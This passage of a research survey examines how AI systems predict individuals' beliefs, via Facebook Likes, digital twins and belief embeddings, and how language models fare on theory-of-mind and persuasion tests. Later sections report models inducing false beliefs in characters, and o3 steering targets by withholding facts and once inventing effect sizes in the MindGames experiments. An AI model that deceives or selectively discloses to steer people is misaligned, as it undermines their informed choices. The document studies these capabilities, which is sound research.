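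Richard Moran makes a related point about belief in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). Someone asked whether he believes in God normally answers by thinking about God, not by reviewing his record of churchgoing. He is making up his mind, and his answer partly settles what he believes. Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop, a resolution that lasts only as long as he stands by it. If the gambler predicts from his history that he'll probably gamble again, he may be right, but he has stopped treating the question as his to decide.

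Such people can still be predictable. A friend who has known the would-be monk since school may be sure that he will go, and a computer might do as well by comparing him with a thousand similar men. Both would be predicting a future commitment, not detecting an existing one. If the computer classified him on that last evening as already committed to the monastery, it would be wrong, even if he entered the next morning.

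Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that there is also a limit on prediction. If the man wants above all to prove the computer wrong, he will stay at home when it announces "monastery" and go to the monastery when it announces "home", so no announcement can be correct. The computer could keep its forecast secret, but Scriven replied that the man might have the same data and work out the forecast himself.

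In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found the gap in this argument. To predict the man, the computer needs enough time to finish a calculation that includes everything he does to second-guess it, and to defy the computer, the man needs enough time to finish one that includes everything it does. For any man, there could be a computer with enough time to predict him, and for any computer, there could be a man with enough time to outwit it. It doesn't follow that a man and a computer could both have enough time against each other. Scriven's argument depends on this being possible, so it doesn't show that anyone is unpredictable in principle.

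Announced forecasts remain a problem, and not only with contrary people. A man undecided between the monastery and ordinary life may hear that a computer has predicted he will become a monk and take it as a sign. The forecast would then come true partly because he heard it, so its success would be poor evidence that the computer had detected an existing commitment.

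## How well do AI systems predict what a particular person believes?

Forecasting the would-be monk's decision from the lives of a thousand similar men assumes that a person believes what people like him believe. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tried this approach on 58,466 American Facebook volunteers, who had each clicked "Like" on an average of 170 items, such as bands, films and brands. Their program compressed the Likes into 100 numbers per person, each standing for a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together, and learned which patterns went with which traits. On users it hadn't learned from, it scored 85% at telling Democrats from Republicans and 82% at telling Christians from Muslims.

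The program could infer traits that people hadn't stated. For example, fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so it relied on weaker clues, such as liking Britney Spears.

The 82% is an AUC (area under the curve), which here means the probability that the program can tell a randomly chosen Christian from a randomly chosen Muslim. Guessing would score 50%. The AUC is not the share of people whose religion the program named correctly, and it ignores how common each group is. That matters because 90% of the users in the religion test were Christian, so calling everybody Christian would have been right for 90% of them but scored an AUC of only 50%.

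Suppose the program labels 900 Christians and 100 Muslims, and its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 82%, a cut-off halfway between the two average scores labels 74% of each group correctly. The program then labels 74 Muslims and 233 Christians as Muslim, so about three-quarters of the people it labels Muslim are Christian.

It also had only two answers to choose from. Nobody in the religion test was Hindu, atheist or undecided, and answers were checked against users' Facebook profiles. If Joan's profile said she was Christian, labelling her a Christian would count as a success whether she believes every line of the creed or goes to church only to sing. Telling groups apart is much easier than working out what one person believes, because a few clues can separate two groups on average even when the members of each group disagree widely about doctrine.

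### Building a digital twin

Language models let researchers ask about almost anything, rather than only a label they fixed in advance. A digital twin is an AI simulation of a particular person, built from data about them. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), its task is to answer new questions as that person would.

Researchers usually put a person's interview, survey answers or behaviour log into a language model's instructions and tell the model to answer as that person. They then ask it a question the person has also answered, leaving that answer out of the instructions, and compare the two answers. *Synthetic Personalities* suggests that companies could also build twins from data they already hold, such as customer records and repeat surveys.

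In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a standard American questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family, and took it again two weeks later. For a revised version of the study, the team used Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from 2026, to build AI simulations of the participants, called twins.

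On 150 survey questions, twins built from the interviews gave the same answer as the real person 69.4% of the time. The figure was 69.3% for twins built from the person's other survey answers and 72.8% for twins built from both. Participants repeated their own answers two weeks later only 79.5% of the time, so even a perfect twin could not be expected to score 100%.

Researchers often adjust for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the widely quoted 85% from an earlier version of Park's study is such a ratio, not the share of answers predicted correctly. The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes weak methods look better than they are. Always guessing the sample's most common answer uses no information about the individual and is right 59.3% of the time, but it scores 75% after the division.

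A more revealing figure is how far a twin gets from the most common answer towards the person's own consistency. For the interview twins, this is

(69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.50

so two hours of conversation closed half the gap. Interviews and surveys together closed about two-thirds of it. Demographic details closed only a twentieth. On questions with ordered answers, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", the correlation between real people and twins with both kinds of data was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between people's own answers on the two occasions.

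Part of this success comes from participants having stated or implied the answers in their interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely matched the interview questions, but participants had still stated the answer to about one question in ten and given some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Deleting a random 80% of each interview lowered accuracy only to 67.1%. An ordinary statistical model reached 72.6% by learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. A high score therefore doesn't require understanding the person as a friend would.

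The twins were worse at predicting what participants did in five games played for real money, where people decided, for instance, how much to share with a stranger or trust a stranger to return. Giving the twins surveys and a two-hour interview about the person's life and values did not make these predictions more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with both were wrong by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone.

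Five of the eleven researchers have stakes in companies that develop such simulations, though they collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed.

### Asking the twins something new

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) is a public dataset for building digital twins. It contains 2,058 Americans' answers to 500 questions about personality, politics, reasoning and economic choices. Answering them took nearly two and a half hours on average. Early twins built from the dataset predicted withheld answers with 72% accuracy, or 88% after dividing by how consistently people repeated their own answers.

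Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share an article or apply for a particular job. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, similar to the earlier results, but this measure gives credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. Random answers scored 0.629. A language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts. The twins, which had hundreds of the person's answers, scored just 0.002 higher than the model with demographics, a difference that could easily be chance.

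The twins looked a little better at telling people apart. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone and 0.08 for no personal information. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order. That may be enough for a campaign to find its most likely supporters, but it doesn't establish what either person thinks.

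Park's twins used a newer model, but their much better performance probably owes more to the questions. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any set-up was only 0.23. The General Social Survey asks about fairly settled attitudes, and Park's survey twins were given the person's other answers to the same questionnaire, whereas Peng's twins had to predict reactions to unfamiliar material. An earlier version of Park's study also calculated correlations across all the questions for one person, which tends to give higher figures because a twin can score well by predicting that the person holds popular opinions.

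### What one belief reveals about another

Someone who believes in miracles probably believes in life after death too. A belief network maps such connections. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) built one from a survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 claims from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true). The claims formed nine clusters, including religion, ghosts and partisan politics, and people's answers tended to go together within each cluster. The researchers gave a language model a person's demographics and one of that person's beliefs, and asked it for the person's views on the other claims in the same cluster.

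A belief embedding represents the connections between beliefs as distances. Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, used nearly 200,000 votes from the website Debate.org, where users took sides on questions from the existence of God to whether Batman could beat Spider-Man. They trained a language model to turn each opinion into a point in a 768-dimensional space, placing opinions close together if the same users tend to hold them. A user's position is the average of the points for her opinions. For a debate she hasn't voted on, the model predicts she'll pick the side nearer to her position.

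The table shows how much different kinds of data improved predictions over a simple baseline. The rows use different measures, so the improvements can't be compared directly between rows.

| Data about the person | Measure | Baseline | With the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | AUC, Christian or Muslim | 50% (guessing) | 82% |
| Demographics (Park and colleagues) | Correct survey answers | 59.3% (most common answer) | 60.4% |
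| Two-hour interview (Park and colleagues) | Correct survey answers | 59.3% (most common answer) | 69.4% |
| 500 survey answers (Peng and colleagues) | Correlation on new outcomes | 0.15 (demographics) | 0.20 |
| One related belief (Chuang and colleagues, with GPT-4o mini) | Average error on the −3 to +3 scale | 1.33 (demographics) | 1.16 |
| Earlier votes (Lee and colleagues) | Correct votes on new debates | 53% (more common side) | 59% |

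One well-chosen belief can help a model predict a person's other beliefs more than a list of demographic facts can. With GPT-4o mini, knowing a person's view on one religious claim cut the average error on other religious claims from 1.68 to 1.31. On partisan claims, the error fell only from 1.19 to 1.15, perhaps because the demographics already included political leaning. Knowing a belief from an unrelated cluster didn't help on average. The models tested were small or old even in 2024, so the absolute errors may be out of date.

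Accuracy varied widely around Lee's average of 59%. When a user was about equally far from both sides of a debate, the prediction was no better than chance. When one side was two and a half times as far away as the other, the user almost always picked the nearer one. Religion was among the more predictable topics because the two sides usually lay far apart. Christians were no easier to predict than atheists. But people who argue about God on a debating site may have more settled opinions than the average churchgoer.

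### From a screen to a motive

None of the methods described so far is designed to work out why a person does what she does, which is what Kleinberg and colleagues wanted algorithms to do. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system designed to do this using screenshots of everything a person does on her computer over several days.

A language model first turns the screenshots into plain observations. Suppose Amy asks ChatGPT to make her paper "more theoretically grounded" and then rejects the new draft as pretentious. A second model looks for observations from the same day that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive to explain them. One observation can support several motives. The model then compares motives from different days in the same way, to separate lasting tendencies from the effects of a single bad day. In Amy's case, it infers that she wants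 to appear theoretically sophisticated but worries about seeming inaccessible.

Nine people gave 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3, to statements about themselves from two systems. The newer system inferred their motives, while the earlier one mostly described what they did. For revealing something important about who they were, the motives scored 1.17 and the descriptions −0.37. For accuracy, the motives scored 1.30 and the descriptions 1.72, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small study. The researchers also interviewed 11 people from a separate group, and one said a therapist would have needed several sessions to reach one of the inferences.

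The system also made mistakes. It treated one man's cooking with friends as a problem for his research, and he briefly wondered whether his life was in disarray. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was bad. The screenshots could show how he spent his evenings, but the model added the judgement that he should spend them differently. Another participant found that some statements misrepresented her because the system had watched her only during spring break.

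People are the obvious judges of their own motives, but they can be wrong. If the system attributed Joan's churchgoing to loyalty to her husband, she might agree because it's true or because it's a kinder explanation than habit. People also often accept descriptions that would fit almost anyone, which could be checked by mixing in statements about a different participant. The ratings also don't test whether a motive predicts anything new.

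### What a chatbot can tell from conversation

Chatbots have less information than a system that watches the whole screen, but people tell them a lot. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examines ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations, and gives the example of a note that the user fears failure, especially in major career decisions. In tests for *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT saved a position on abortion after researchers wrote to it as someone with political opinions. Saving an opinion that a user has expressed is much easier than inferring an unstated one.

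*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested whether language models can infer people's political alignment from their posts on Debate.org and Reddit. Two models could do so reliably, even from discussions that weren't explicitly political. They did substantially better when the researchers combined guesses from many posts by the same person, especially when the more confident guesses were given more weight.

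Combining guesses can turn weak evidence into strong evidence. If each guess were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of 25 guesses would be right about 85% of the time. But real errors aren't independent. If a left-wing man writes mostly about hunting and pickup trucks, the model may misjudge his politics from every post.

Forum users write for an audience and often to argue, while someone talking to a chatbot may only want help with a spreadsheet. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) asked people to rate a chatbot's account of their political views, based on their own conversations with it. In one sample answer, a chatbot inferred a "practical, centrist mindset" from a person's concern for accurate data and clear communication. In another, a chatbot declined to guess because the user hadn't mentioned politics. Declining was more careful,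 since people of every party care about accurate data.

These inferences were about politics, though the last study also had the chatbot describe people's personalities. As for religion, Joan might well mention choir practice to a chatbot. That would be enough to guess that she goes to church, but not that she believes in God.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Simulated people resemble one another too much. In Peng's studies, the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. In Park's, the spread of answers from simulations based on demographics was 70% of the real spread. Using interviews and surveys raised it to 87%.

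Simulated people's attitudes also match their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 among Park's real participants, 0.57 for the demographic simulations, and 0.38 for the twins with interviews and surveys. Simulated conservatives disagree with one another less often than real ones do. A twin of Joan might therefore express the opinions on abortion or evolution that usually accompany weekly churchgoing, whether or not Joan holds them.

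More data doesn't always prevent such stereotyping. On average, Peng's full twins differed from demographic twins by 13% of the answer scale, and from the people they were meant to represent by 25%. Park's twins with interviews and surveys did slightly better, agreeing with the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a prediction from demographics.

Accuracy varies between groups. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, so Joan's twin would probably be less accurate than average. In Park's study, using interviews and surveys together reduced the accuracy gaps by education and income but widened the gap by religious attendance from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Using interviews alone widened the gap between racial groups by 1.8 points. Accuracy for members of small religions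 is even harder to assess, because a sample of a thousand Americans will contain very few Sikhs or Jehovah's Witnesses.

Twins also tend to have more knowledge than the people they represent. In Peng's studies, the twins were usually right on questions with objectively correct answers, including questions that their human counterparts got wrong. A model that can't keep its own knowledge out of its predictions will miss many of a person's mistaken beliefs, which are the ones most worth detecting.

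These studies barely test whether AI systems can predict how a person's beliefs will change. Park's participants repeated the survey after two weeks, an interval the researchers chose to measure consistency and considered too short for many attitudes to change. Lee and colleagues didn't study change over time. The closest evidence comes from five experiments in Park's study, in which participants read different versions of a story or faced different situations. The five effects had much the same order of size in the twins as in real people, but even when the twins were based on interviews and surveys, the typical effect was about five times too large. Anyone using such twins to estimate how far an argument would move people might greatly overestimate its effect.

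None of these studies tested faith or lasting commitment. They compared simulations with profile labels, survey answers, votes, choices in short games and people's opinions of themselves. Interviews helped Park's twins answer questions about religion, but a correct answer about Joan's religion this month doesn't show what she would do if her church closed or her vicar turned out to be a fraud.

To test that, researchers would have to record each twin's forecast, wait for something to strain the person's commitment, and see what she did. They would also need to look separately at the people who left, because if 95% of churchgoers carried on after a scandal, twins that predicted everyone would stay would be right 95% of the time without having identified anyone's faith.

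## Can language models keep track of what other people believe?

To predict the mistakes that digital twins tended to miss, a language model has to reason from what a person believes rather than what is true. Psychologists use the false-belief test to check whether young children can do this.

In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves it to a box. Experimenters ask a child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, explain that experimenters also ask where the marble is now and where it was at first, to check that the child has followed the story. Children begin to understand false beliefs at about three or four, but the ability isn't fully stable until they are five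 or six.

A child or a computer can also pass without thinking about Sally's beliefs at all. As Moore, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough. We can expose the rule by changing the story:

| Story | Where the rule sends Sally | Where her beliefs and desires send her |
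|---|---|---|
| The original | Basket | Basket |
| Anne texts Sally that the marble is now in the box | Basket | Box |
| Anne sends the text, but Sally thinks Anne is teasing her | Basket | Basket |
| Sally has come back only for her coat | Basket | Coat hook |

A second rule, "people believe what they're told", would fix the answer about the text message but fail when Sally thinks Anne is teasing. Someone who reasons from what Sally believes and wants doesn't need a new rule for each case.

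### The early dispute

Michal Kosinski, who had earlier led the study of Facebook Likes, gave stories like these to language models. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026), GPT-3.5 answered 93% of them correctly, performing at the level of a nine-year-old.

Tomer Ullman replied in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In one of Kosinski's stories, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if she expected chocolate. It also failed many similar variations of stories it had passed.

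Kosinski's later version of the study used forty new tasks, which a research assistant wrote without knowing the hypothesis, so that the models couldn't have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. (The two ages come from different sets of tasks, so they don't mean that GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5.)

The failures were also hard to interpret. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small steps. They found that models often went wrong because they didn't infer that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what's inside. A system could make that mistake and still understand that people act on their beliefs.

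### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Readers of the Sally story are told that she has left the room, but in everyday life we usually have to work out who has missed what. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,147 two-sentence stories that require this inference. Language models drafted the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human judges all approved.

In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Is she likely to know about the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report them? A third question adds that she paid, and asks whether that was reasonable. Gu and colleagues tested 21 models, of which GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest. These are some of the stronger ones:

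| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 97.0% | 67.8% | 26.7% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A model that scores 25% is making the same mistake repeatedly. It usually answers that buying the crisps was unreasonable, even after answering that Mary didn't know about the mould. The wording may partly explain this, since paying for mouldy crisps is a bad idea in one sense, whatever Mary knew. But people were more consistent across the three questions, and the question about what she will do doesn't have that ambiguity.

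Suppose a chatbot has read that the vicar has disbanded the choir, but Joan, who goes to church to sing, hasn't heard yet. A chatbot with this weakness could correctly answer that she doesn't know, but still predict that she'll stay at home on Sunday.

Gu and colleagues reminded three models of their own answers about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o's score rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on predicting behaviour but reached only 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state didn't help GPT-4o predict behaviour.

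Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its behaviour score to 62.8%, but its reasoning could still lead to the wrong answer. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep a safe distance because of the snake, which the neighbour didn't know about.

### When the user is the one who is wrong

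In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) argued that research on theory of mind had overlooked the more basic ability to tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. Their later study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Some took the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?"

If a user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?", the answer is yes, whether or not X is true. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when X was true and 64.4% when X was false. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

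When a user stated a false belief, the models tended to correct the claim instead of acknowledging that the user believed it, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025). Models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the sentence was about someone else ("Mary believes that…"), their accuracy was only 1.6% lower for false beliefs than for true ones. If the models couldn't represent false beliefs, they should have done as badly with Mary's as with the user's.

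Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, argue that models asked about a speaker's belief in X instead answer whether X is true. They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, including four versions of Qwen 3.5, released in 2026. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

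In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of responses checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, the responses that checked it were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. The same prompts might have encouraged both the fact-checking and the errors, so Nguyen and Salim tested instructions that forbade or required fact-checking. For "I believe" and three similar phrases, forbidding it raised average accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, while requiring it lowered accuracy to 37.2%.

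Nguyen and Salim also tried reducing the weight each model gave to the words of the claim while producing its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, and the model remained almost as good at judging whether the claims themselves were true. The other nine models improved little or not at all. The researchers didn't test closed models such as GPT-5, which may behave differently.

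A user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will usually welcome a correction. But a system that takes notes for a psychiatrist has to record a patient's false beliefs as beliefs, because they may matter for the diagnosis.

### Arranging what people see

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave models a more active task. Each model had to give characters particular beliefs by controlling what the characters saw, without talking to them. In a practice example, Olivia must end up in the conference room believing that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it's in the filing cabinet. One solution is to put the laptop in the drawer while she watches, send her to the conference room, and then move it to the cabinet. Some goals involved beliefs about other people's beliefs, and many tasks combined two or three goals.

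The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks, made up of 120 sets of goals in each of five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people also each did 15 of the tasks by dragging characters and objects around a screen.

GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. Its whole advantage came from inducing false beliefs, as these success rates, calculated from the study's data, show:

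| | True beliefs | False beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% |
| People | 89% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | under 1% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, did as well as GPT-5 at giving characters true beliefs but failed almost every task that involved a false one. The characters all start in the same room, so a model may often be able to give them true beliefs just by doing everything in front of them. To give Olivia a false belief, it has to work out which events she should not see.

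Slater and colleagues see it as a good sign for safety that false beliefs were harder to induce than true ones, because models may be better at informing people than at deceiving them. They also note that the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 (8 percentage points) than for people (35). The result is therefore least reassuring for the most capable model they tested.

The human score may understate what people can do. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't complete two practice tasks, but the rest were online participants earning about £9 an hour, with no particular reason to care what the characters believed. People also did unexpectedly badly in a pilot that, like the models' version, used only text.

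The models were also more sensitive to the setting than people were. Across the models, the odds of success were 27% lower at a wedding reception than in a government building, although the goals were the same. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5. Its success rate on false beliefs typically varied by about 4 percentage points between settings, compared with 2 for people. But each setting had only 88 such tasks, so chance could produce differences of that size.

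### A model of minds or a set of shortcuts?

Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. A system with causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. A system with associative theory of mind has learned which cues go with which behaviour, as in the rule about where people look for things. Either kind of system might also fail for a more ordinary reason, such as losing track of a long plan.

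Forgetting probably doesn't explain the SimpleToM results, because the stories are only two sentences long. The effect of the reminders suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could work out what Mary knew but often didn't use it. That would be strange in a system with a good causal model. AutoToM, for example, calculates explicitly with beliefs and goals, so Mary's ignorance would automatically affect its prediction of what she does. The failure would be less strange in a system that had learned to associate mouldy food with complaints.

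Memory and planning probably matter more in Slater's tasks. With each extra goal, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on false beliefs fell by about 60%, and people also did worse.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a finished story and asked the models about the characters' beliefs. GPT-5 got at least one question wrong for 102 of the 440 false-belief tasks, yet it had produced the required beliefs in 74 of those 102. If it used one model of the characters' minds both to answer and to act, we'd expect it to fail at both on the same tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed some of this pattern, producing the required beliefs in 52% of the tasks where it had answered every question correctly and 31% of the rest. For GPT-5 the figures were 82% and 73%. Random mistakes would also weaken the link between answering and acting, so the result is evidence against a single shared model but doesn't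 rule one out.

Changing one feature of a story at a time would give better evidence. If accuracy drops when the story gets longer but nobody's beliefs change, that suggests a problem with memory. If accuracy drops when the setting changes from a hospital to a hotel, the system is probably relying on associations with the setting.

A system with a causal model should also give consistent answers. If we add that Mary noticed the mould through a crack in the lid, the system should change its answers about what she believes, what she'll do, what she might say to the cashier and whether she'll be surprised when she opens the can. If it changed only the first answer, that would suggest it had learned to handle questions about belief separately from questions about behaviour.

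Researchers could also make the system find out what someone knows and wants before trying to influence them, as Moore and colleagues do in the MindGames experiments. Or they could look for the part of a language model that represents Mary's ignorance, alter it, and see whether all the related predictions change. Nguyen and Salim's experiment with Llama was a crude version of this, since it changed how the model used the words of a claim rather than any representation of the user's belief.

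A system that relies on enough shortcuts might still pass every test anyone thought of, and fail only in situations unlike those it had learned from.

### People misread one another too

Adults pass the Sally test easily, but they often misjudge what the people around them think. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether imagining yourself in another person's place helps you judge them accurately. For example, participants tried to identify emotions from faces, tell fake smiles from real ones, or predict which activities their spouses would prefer. The researchers told some participants to take the other person's perspective.

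In a separate survey of 336 people, 68% expected the instruction to make participants more accurate. There was no consistent evidence that it did. If anything, it made them less accurate, and it occasionally made them more confident.

Imagining another perspective did make people less egocentric, but what they relied on instead of their own views was no more accurate. Egocentrism can help when two people are alike. Eyal and colleagues cite a study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately if they had assumed their spouses shared their own.

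In the final experiment, participants who learned the other person's perspective through conversation became more accurate, while those who only imagined it did not. The first group could discuss the other person's opinions before trying to predict them, according to Americans for BGU's *Don’t Assume How Someone is Feeling, Just Ask*. Joan's daughter might learn less from an evening of imagining what church means to her mother than from ten minutes of talking with her, because imagining gives her no new evidence.

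GPT-4o also did no better with the general instruction to consider everyone's mental state, though probably for a different reason, since Mary's story already contained all the information it needed. In ordinary use, a chatbot often lacks information it needs but can ask for it. Tests built on finished stories don't measure whether it asks when it should, or how well it interprets an evasive answer.

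### What the tests leave out

Researchers keep the beliefs in these tests simple so that they can check the model's answers against a correct one. Sally believes the marble is in the basket because she put it there. She will stop believing it as soon as she looks, and nobody will think less of her for changing her mind. In Slater's tasks, characters form beliefs only from what they directly observe, and they always go where the model sends them. Suzgun's questions use claims that are clearly true or false.

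Joan's belief that she will see her husband again doesn't rest on a single observation, and no experimenter can check whether it is true. She may be surer of it on some days than on others. Giving it up might feel like abandoning him, and she might find it awkward to face her friends in the choir. A model could keep perfect track of what she has seen and heard and still have no basis for predicting whether she would give up the belief.

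Even the example of Olivia's laptop raises questions of this kind if she is loyal to a colleague. Suppose she comes back, opens the drawer and finds it empty. She no longer thinks the laptop is there, so the false-belief test is over. She might conclude that her colleague borrowed it or that he stole it, depending on how much she trusts him. If a security guard offers to show her the footage, she might say that she doesn't need to see it.

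## Does knowing a person's mind make an AI more persuasive?

A security guard trying to convince Olivia that her colleague stole the laptop would probably do better if he first found out what she knew and how much she trusted that colleague. Moore and colleagues call this planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change them. They built a game, MindGames, to test whether people and AI systems can do this and whether persuasion depends on it.

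### Saying just enough

In MindGames, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three policies on AI. Each proposal may raise, lower or not affect the speed at which language models develop, their safety, and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five and picks whichever proposal seems best by its own values.

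In one of Moore and colleagues' examples, the persuader wants A and the target starts out preferring C. The target likes speed, safety and trust. The numbers below are consistent with their example. An asterisk marks a fact the target doesn't know.

| Proposal | Speed | Safety | Trust | Total from what the target knows | Total after two disclosures | Total from all nine facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
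| A | +1* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | +1* | 0 | +1* | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | −1* | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader should reveal that A increases speed and that C reduces safety, which makes the target prefer A. It should also withhold B's two advantages, because the target would choose B if it knew them. Every statement is true, but a persuader who wins has steered the target away from the proposal it would have chosen with all the facts.

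A persuader who disclosed facts at random would rarely win. With n random disclosures, repeats allowed, the probability is

P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then disclosing both useful ones. The result peaks at 7.5% with six disclosures. Beyond six, the persuader is too likely to reveal a harmful fact.

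In the "revealed" version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the "hidden" version, the persuader has to ask or guess.

### o3 against human persuaders

Moore and colleagues compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran three experiments, each with a more lifelike target than the last.

In the first experiment, the target was a bot that always chose the best proposal given what it knew. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. The human results came from 124 people who had taken part in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). In the second experiment, people played the target using values the researchers assigned, and earned a dollar if they made the best choice by those values. In the third, people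 played the target using their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

| Target | Target's mind | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% (about 200 games) | 29% (202) |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% (about 200) | 22% (199) |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% (43) | 34% (44) |
| Person with assigned values | Revealed | 66% (35) | 35% (62) |
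| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% (23) | 37% (57) |
| Person with own values | Revealed | 94% (18) | 54% (48) |

When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than chance. Human persuaders asked more questions than o3 (6.1 per game against 4.7) and disclosed fewer facts (2.5 against 5.3). In one game, o3 praised proposal A for speed and public trust, both of which the bot disliked, before asking what the bot liked. o3 then claimed that A's effect on safety was several times larger than its other effects, although the game gave no effect sizes, and the bot ignored the claim.

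People did no better when they could see the bot's mind than when they couldn't. They seem to have been fairly good at finding out its preferences but rather bad at working out which facts would persuade it. Some people never won, while a few won every game. An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, had shown the same pattern as o3. It succeeded 78% of the time when the bot's mind was revealed, but did not clearly beat chance when it was hidden.

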